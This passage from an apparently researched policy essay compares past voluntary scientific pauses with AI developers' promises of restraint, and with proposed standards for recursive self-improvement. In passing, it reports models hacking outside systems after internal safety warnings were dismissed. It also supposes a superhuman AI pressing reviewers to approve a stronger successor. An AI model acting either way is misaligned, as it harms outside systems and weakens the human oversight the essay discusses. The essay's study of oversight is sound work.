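Weart thought the secrecy might have changed the course of the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it was suitable. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when a senior colleague asked too. German physicists, who did not have his figure, concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. They chose heavy water instead and never got enough of it.

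However, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, found that Germany had good reasons to give up on graphite. By their corrected figures, the best German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the graphites that Fermi tested. The Americans made theirs pure enough by using an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed whatever coke was available. Werner Heisenberg had also predicted the same value as the secret figure in 1939, so it would not have been a surprise.

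According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians generally think Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists did not expect a bomb to be ready in time for the war. Secrecy may still have helped. Breit's system and Szilard's persuasion withheld work on plutonium that Weart thinks might have given the Germans an essential clue, but nobody has shown that this secrecy delayed a German bomb.

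Even if it did, this is a weak precedent for slowing down together, because the secrecy was meant to help one side win a race. American physicists agreed to stop publishing but continued their research, and Szilard spent the same months asking the government to pay for more of it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Biologists once agreed to stop some research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of her teachers feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, were moving genes between species.

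In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up rules, and called for an international conference early the next year. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven signatories, so some of the people furthest ahead were giving up part of their lead.

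*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many scientists objected to the letter but that they all observed the moratorium. Berg and Singer helped to organise the conference that followed, so they have an interest in its reputation, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also says that everyone observed the moratorium.

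The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with 16 journalists watching, and decided over some loud opposition that research should resume under strict guidelines. The NIH issued the guidelines in July 1976, and they required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. For the riskiest, researchers had to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

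The NIH funded most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. That helps explain why the 1976 rules worked, but not why biologists held off during the seven months before the conference, when there were no such rules. Biologists who depended on NIH grants may have guessed that defying the letter would be unwise. Still, this is the best evidence from the five cases that scientists will stop because their colleagues ask them to.

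The agreement came under strain once there was money to be made. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers then raced to clone the gene for insulin, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the process. The guidelines did not legally bind private companies that took no NIH money.

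However, biotechnology firms in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decided to accommodate regulation, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, an account of the historian Robin Scheffler's work. Scheffler (2025) argues that the debates over hazards helped the commercial industry operate. A company planning a laboratory may prefer a strict rule to not knowing what the rule will be.

The dangers that prompted the moratorium never appeared. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg wrote that scientists had by then carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The moratorium is evidence that scientists will stop work they believe to be dangerous, but not that stopping prevented a disaster. It also delayed research that turned out to be safe, which is what opponents of an AI slowdown fear.

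### Bird flu, 2012–2013

H5N1 influenza has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would pause such work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

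The pause lasted a year, and no breach came to light. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the leaders of both teams had signed, and the NIH had funded both studies. Governments also had powers besides funding. The Dutch authorities made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish, though they granted it. Both papers came out in 2012, after the board changed its mind.

In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over. They said that scientists should resume work in countries that had settled the safety conditions, but that those working in the United States or with US funding should wait for the government's rules, which followed within weeks. Critics of the research were not satisfied. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza and two other viruses. That pause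 lasted until December 2017, three times as long as the scientists' voluntary one.

Research resumed after both pauses. The flu researchers had wanted time to explain their work and agree on precautions, and had never offered to abandon the research.

### Edited babies, 2015–2019

Scientists had less control over heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies convened a summit in Washington, whose organisers stated that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe enough and had broad public support. But the statement did not name anyone to decide when these conditions had been met, and a researcher who ignored it faced no set penalty.

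In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none had raised the alarm publicly. Relying on a community to police itself is risky because colleagues may disapprove of a project and still keep quiet about it.

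The sanctions came from the state. Chinese regulations already prohibited what he did, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he did not go ahead.

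In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for governments to commit to a moratorium of fixed length. One of them was Berg, who had been one of the main organizers of the voluntary restraint in 1974.

The consensus held for almost three years, until one small team broke it. Unlike Szilard's plan, it did not then collapse, because most scientists condemned He and few had much to gain by copying him. Investors have since taken more interest. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

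### Mirror life, from 2024

Many molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

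Some of the 38 had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up a project working towards one. The group thought the technology was at least ten years away, so researchers had invested little in it and no company was selling a product that depended on it. The group also did not oppose making mirror-image molecules for medicines, which chemists can do without building anything that reproduces.

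The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* reports that mirror life came up again in February 2025, when 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Scientists held a conference on it in Paris that June. Nobody has yet been close to making a mirror organism and had to stop, so the agreement has not faced a real test. It does show that researchers can act a decade early, which Szilard tried and failed to do in 1935.

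### How AGI development compares

| Case | Who could have broken the agreement | Money at stake | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories | Funding for nuclear power | Nobody | Collapsed in weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists | Little | Journal editors | Held into the war, but research continued |
| Recombinant DNA | Many university laboratories | Little at first, a lot by 1977 | NIH, from 1976 | Held for seven months, then became rules |
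| Bird flu | A few specialised laboratories | Little | NIH and other authorities | Held for a year |
| Edited babies | Any team with the skills and a clinic | Some | Courts, afterwards | Broken after three years |
| Mirror life | A few laboratories, none of them close | Little so far | Funders | Not yet tested |

Frontier AI has few developers, but that does not guarantee an agreement. In 1939 the teams in Paris and at Columbia could not agree to keep their results quiet, even though nobody else was doing the same experiment. The French did not know how few rivals they had, and they had no evidence that those rivals would keep quiet. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi might have persuaded them, because he was a leading scientist and they knew he was a competitor. Fermi did not send one, but the heads of the AI companies have at least endorsed a slower pace in public.

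Breaches are harder to detect in AI. Scientists usually publish because they want credit, so a physicist who broke Szilard's pact would have revealed the breach by publishing, and He Jiankui announced his own gene-editing experiment. An AI company can break an agreement in secret and still profit from it. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to the secret weapons programmes that the physicists feared than to university biology.

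Berg also had the authority to stop an experiment in his own laboratory. Researchers at an AI company usually can't stop their work on their own authority, and the chief executives, who can, answer to investors. The NIH could cut off funding to people who broke the safety rules, whereas investors, the companies' nearest equivalent to the NIH, are more likely to withdraw from a company that falls behind. A government could take over the NIH's role by making access to chips or public contracts depend on good conduct. If the bills in Congress pass, the US government could also block models.

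The successful pauses were also short and had a task that could be finished. The biologists of 1974 needed a conference and a set of precautions, and they could do other experiments while they waited. AI developers who want time for alignment research do not know how long it will take, and they would be slowing down their main business. The AI researchers who met in 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had held their conference, agreed on principles that did not specify any experiment to stop or a date to start again.

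Supporters of voluntary restraint can still take a good deal from this record. Twice, leading scientists in a competitive field stopped before any law required it, and so did their rivals in other countries. The pauses lasted seven months and a year, which is not much shorter than the longest delay the AI Futures Project expects from domestic limits. The record therefore does not rule out a voluntary agreement among AGI developers, if they need it to last only a year.

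But nobody in these cases gave up potential profits close to those AI companies are pursuing. The biologists broke their rules in the race for insulin, which was worth far less. Where restraint lasted for years, a government was usually involved, through its funding or its courts. The main exception is Breit's committee, whose members shared a fear of a common enemy and did not have to stop their work.

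Hurlbut (2025) observes in *Taking responsibility* that people still treat Asilomar as a model for scientists who want to govern themselves. Berg wrote in 2004 that the approach would not succeed as well with newer controversies, which often involved economic self-interest and deep ethical and religious conflicts. He thought the scientists of 1975 had compromised partly because they wanted their research to continue and did not want others to write the rules. AI developers have the same motive now that Congress is considering bills, but it weakens whenever a bill looks unlikely to pass.

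## Have AI developers kept their promises to one another?

AI companies have been promising restraint since at least 2018, so a developer deciding whether to trust its rivals can check whether they have kept their promises. The companies made most of these promises to the public or to a government, and few directly to one another. Some of the most important no longer apply if a rival doesn't show similar restraint.

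### The offer to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI could keep this promise forever without doing anything, because the other project has to share its values, take safety seriously and be ahead, and OpenAI judges all three. Anthropic might now meet the condition on timing, but leaders of both companies think AI could take over AI research by 2028, so neither is clearly ahead. The clause suits a race with an obvious leader and hardly applies when developers are a few months apart. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers take the fewest precautions when they are that close.

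It is also unclear whether the clause still stands. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out a new list in April that omits the clause, although he promised in the same document to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer rival. But the Charter was still on the company's website in June.

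Altman instead said he expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This suits a close race better, because it doesn't require any developer to be ahead. But it doesn't specify when OpenAI must cooperate, so a rival could not say when OpenAI had failed to honour it.

### Six months in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers could not arrange it quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

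No leading developer paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk had registered the company that became xAI in March, and announced it publicly in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but this was OpenAI's own timetable. He thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

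The companies broke no promise, because they had not made one. In 1974, the biologists Cohen and Boyer signed a letter asking scientists to postpone the kind of experiments that the two of them were leading. By contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though they controlled the training runs it covered. Most of the people who did sign had no such runs to stop.

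### What the companies told governments

Four months later, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made promises to President Biden, which he announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and sharing information about risks across the industry. Nine more companies joined later.

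In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies using only what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, but it published nothing that would let a rival check, so the rival has little more reason to trust it than if the weights were unprotected.

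In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next international summit, in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risk below that level, which is the closest the industry has come to a joint promise to stop.

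Four more companies signed afterwards. By late 2025, twelve had published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from all the others would have scored 52%, so competitors were already doing much of what each company lacked. However, the scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them.

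Some promises about disclosure were easier to check. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, according to Time magazine, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The lawmakers could make the accusation because the dates of the release and the report were public. Outsiders have no similar way to check the promise not to develop an intolerably risky model, because each company chooses its own threshold, measures its own models against it and may change it later.

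### Limits that depend on rivals

Three companies have also said in their frameworks what they might do if a competitor did not hold back.

| Company and framework | Version | What happens if others do not hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | May loosen limits in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state, after consulting governments |
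| Anthropic, same policy | October 2024 | May lower its safeguards if any developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but would admit the risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, same policy | February 2026 | No longer pledges to stop alone; would delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | May adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
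| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | February 2025 | May make its own measures depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

Anthropic pledged not to train a more powerful model without adequate safeguards ready. It initially made an exception for a global emergency, but a year later an ordinary competitor could trigger the exception, and in 2026 the company dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

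A company in a stag hunt might well write a clause of this kind, since holding back alone is its worst outcome. Dropping a promise before having to break it also has some merit. But when several companies have such clauses, the least careful developer can release all the others from their promises, one after another. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has gone ahead, and it may be wrong about systems it cannot see. OpenAI's version guards against this better than the others. The company promises that before adjusting anything, it will confirm that the risks really have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

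Desmarais recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for the armed forces. The dispute was over military use, not the speed of AI development. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War to fill the gap. OpenAI maintained that its contract kept similar limits, so it may not have undercut Anthropic as badly as the timing suggests. Some users left ChatGPT for Claude in protest, and by April investors valued the two companies about equally, at $800 billion. Losing a customer to a rival did not ruin Anthropic, but a company might find it harder to recover from losing its lead in capabilities.

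### Testing each other's models

Cooperation has gone best where each company got something it could use. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August, and each allowed the other to report unflattering results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they made few errors but were less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

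The exercise covered models already available to the public, so neither company revealed what it was building. The two companies did not trust each other much beyond that. On 1 August WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

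In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to formalize their testing of each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("Report: OpenAI and Anthropic are in talks to stress-test each other") gives the terms. Under a legally binding contract, each company would have searched the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and dangers and guaranteed not to keep any of the other's data. Unreleased models were again excluded. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies quietly dropped the deal once it had reached the contract stage, and treats this as proof of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. One negotiation is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the original headline said only that the companies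 "neared" a deal. Still, they found it hard to commit to repeating tests that had produced good results the first time.

The Frontier Model Forum has lasted longer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, not then including xAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to spot Chinese companies copying their models. Each member loses money when somebody copies its model, so the members have a commercial reason to cooperate on this as well as a safety reason. Like the American physicists of 1940, they also have a common opponent. Outsiders cannot see what the members exchange.

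### The White House Accord

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were talking about creating a standards body, and their talks had begun before Amodei called for one, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three had been working together on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). When Fortune's editor asked Altman why he did not get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and make a plan, he answered, "I think that will happen" (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

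Amodei and Musk did end up in a room together on 29 September, at the White House with President Trump, though other executives signed for OpenAI and Google. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries the signatures of Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training frontier models should have:

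1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

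The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility that the measures will one day become law. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while David Sacks saw it as the companies "accepting responsibility", Basu reports.

The document is far from a pact. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes its statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". All four layers report upwards within a single company, so a rival learns very little from them about whether it is safe to slow down. The regular meetings are closer to the old idea of a community of developers, and their value depends on what the companies are willing to say there.

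On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people doing something like the work of the second layer, but no one who had to listen to them. The board committee in the fourth layer might fill that role. On the third layer, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found two weeks later that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

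The public can read the accord, but not the voluntary framework that the same administration had agreed on in August, under which the government may review frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others accepted the framework at a White House meeting, and officials then decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A company that was not at the meeting therefore cannot tell whether the participants are following it.

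### Who has slowed down since September

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company giving up time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that Amodei is prepared to wait longer if necessary. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his figures, Anthropic may have given up a large part of any lead it had.

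Anthropic did not make the delay depend on anyone else, but the delay fits its February 2026 policy of holding back if it were leading, as it arguably was. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter there pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If those researchers stay in safety, the move could matter more than the six-week delay.

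It is harder to say how much the delay slows Anthropic, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started, and it can keep working on its existing models in the meantime. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, when it was already under way and less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. This is weak evidence against the view that shareholders immediately punish any caution, since it covers only one morning's trading and the essay announcing the delay contained other news.

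Some who want a slowdown think the step is far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that companies are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself to set a good example. On this view, the step makes up for only a little of the acceleration that Anthropic helped cause.

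OpenAI has said much the same as Anthropic about the need to slow down. In September Altman told Fortune that the company could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on monitoring and alignment. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that it need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to work on safety. OpenAI acted on the promise about evaluators roughly two months later, in November, when it announced agreements with four such groups. The promise on capabilities is vaguer and harder to judge. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched several products meant to make AI more independent and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

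Google and xAI have given rivals less evidence that they are keeping their promises. Both signed the accord, and Google has taken part in the safety talks, but by early December no delay comparable to Anthropic's had come to light at either company. Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call in September, predicted on 10 November that xAI's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, November 2026). His prediction does not prove that xAI is careless, but it suggests that at least one of the four who endorsed a slower pace saw no reason to stop trying to catch up. Anthropic's delay gives xAI more time to catch up.

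### Keeping a discovery quiet

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) does not name the algorithms or reveal the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

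In 1939 the groups at Columbia and in Paris had made the same discovery, and neither could be sure that the other would keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a similar position and managed to coordinate, but their agreement was easier to reach. They gave up some prestige but no product, a leak would hurt them too because they rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, and they had a government to tell. Like the physicists of 1940, they are holding back publication. Neither company agreed to stop building the models that make such discoveries, and a third developer with a similar model might find the weaknesses and say so.

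### Trust inside the companies

Researchers at different companies can trust one another only if they are free to talk to people outside their own company. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

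The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, the outside evaluator, was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

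Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the information is confidential. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may have good reason to stop staff from passing on secrets, and researchers may honestly believe that an evaluator needs them. The effect on everyone else is much the same either way. A researcher at OpenAI who finds something alarming now has to wonder what they are allowed to share, and a rival that hoped to hear about problems through its researchers' contacts will expect to hear less.

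OpenAI has also disappointed its safety staff. In July 2023 it promised a new team working on the control of superintelligence 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that share. Nobody outside the company could have measured the team's share at the time.

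Anthropic was founded by a group of people who left OpenAI, partly over how to develop AI safely. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, traces the race towards more powerful models to the deep split between the two companies. The split makes their joint work of 2025 and 2026 more impressive, but their leaders, who are among those who would most need to trust each other, have a history of not doing so.

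### Which promises held

| Promise or action | Cost of keeping it | Can a rival check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step aside for a safer leader (OpenAI, 2018) | Enormous | Yes | Never used, and perhaps no longer in force |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Low | Yes | Twelve of twenty companies had done so by late 2025 |
| Not develop a model with intolerable risks (Seoul, 2024) | High | Barely | Unknown |
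| Test each other's released models (2025) | Low | Yes | Done once; a second deal fell short or stalled |
| Share information on threats (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) | Low | Members only | Apparently working |
| Set up four layers of control (accord, 2026) | Moderate | In part | Too early to tell |
| Delay a training run (Anthropic, 2026) | Possibly high | In part | Due to last until January |
| Withhold cryptographic methods (2026) | Low | Yes | Announced on 5 December |

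The companies have been best at keeping promises that require little sacrifice, give each side something in return and are visibly broken if a company fails to deliver. How much a company must sacrifice seems to matter most. Anyone could see whether OpenAI had stepped aside for a rival, but visibility does little to secure a promise that would mean giving up the race to build AGI. The Forum's members appear to share information even though hardly anyone can see them do it.

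There are too few cases to be sure whether AI developers keep their promises to one another, and they have mostly not yet had to act on the promises that would require the most sacrifice. No developer has yet had to choose in public between keeping a promise and staying at the frontier. Where companies thought they might face that choice, they wrote exceptions into their commitments beforehand, and Anthropic withdrew its strictest pledge.

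Anthropic's delay later in the same year does not fit this pattern, because it may have been costly and nobody had promised anything in return. The company also acted rather than making a pledge, so rivals did not have to wonder whether it would follow through. If another leading company postpones a training run in the coming months, that will be the first example of restraint spreading from one developer to another. If Grok 5 or some other model takes the lead while Anthropic waits, the next company to consider a delay will remember that a competitor got ahead.

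## Can a standard for self-improvement be written and checked?

Before other companies can match Anthropic's restraint, they must all agree on what to refrain from doing. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would favour a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions". Such conditions are hard to write down, even for people who want the same thing.

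The working group that Conitzer joined at the FAR.AI event in October 2026 tried to write a standard for recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for going ahead with RSI. One person assigned to the group could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were fairly concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security first, while others were enormous, such as deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Somebody also made what Conitzer thinks was a serious proposal to ensure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

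Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because the members had different futures in mind. In the mildest, RSI produces a much stronger version of today's AI, which easily hacks computers and proves theorems but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist. In a more drastic one, AI runs factories and robots by itself but still reasons in terms that people can follow. In the most extreme, people cannot understand what the AI is doing even if it tries to consult them, which he compares to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or Turkey.

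Better computer security would help a lot in the mildest future and very little in the most extreme. Conitzer notes that Anthropic's June essay on RSI did not predict any immediate change in how industry or society works, which does not sound like the extreme case. A company that expects the mild future could therefore propose, in good faith, a standard that a more worried rival would consider useless.

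Conitzer would like people to learn to think clearly about these outcomes before anyone starts RSI. Some researchers hope to let AI do the alignment research instead, but he calls relying on that a "Hail Mary". Developers who disagree about where RSI leads could still agree on a rule that limits something they can already measure.

### What each rule would measure

| Rule | What an inspector would check | How a company could comply and still go fast |
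|---|---|---|
| A person approves each step | Who approved what, and when | Approve whatever the AI proposes |
| A cap on the share of compute for capability research | How much computing power each project uses | Call capability research safety research, or get more out of each chip |
| Outsiders judge whether risk has passed a threshold | Test results, staff surveys, internal estimates | Dispute a borderline result |
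| A wait before a new model may help to build the next | When training ended and what the model did afterwards | Carry on with the previous model |

A human signature does not show that the person understood what they were signing. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who is told that an AI has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, researchers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing for an even stronger successor. An inspector could count how often approvers refuse and how long they spend on each decision, though a low refusal rate might only mean that the proposals are good.

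A cap on research compute, the rule in Gan's model of a slower take-off, is easier to audit. The evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's figures on training compute in autumn 2026, during an eleven-week study of how far AI was accelerating the company's research. Sorting the work into categories is harder, because a better way of supervising a model can make the model both safer and more useful.

A cap might also become looser over time without anyone changing it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If AI keeps helping researchers get more from each chip, progress can speed up while the share of compute stays the same, so the cap would have to keep falling to remain as strict.

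A risk threshold comes closest to what people care about, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how outsiders might judge one. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and neither side could be sure whether they had.

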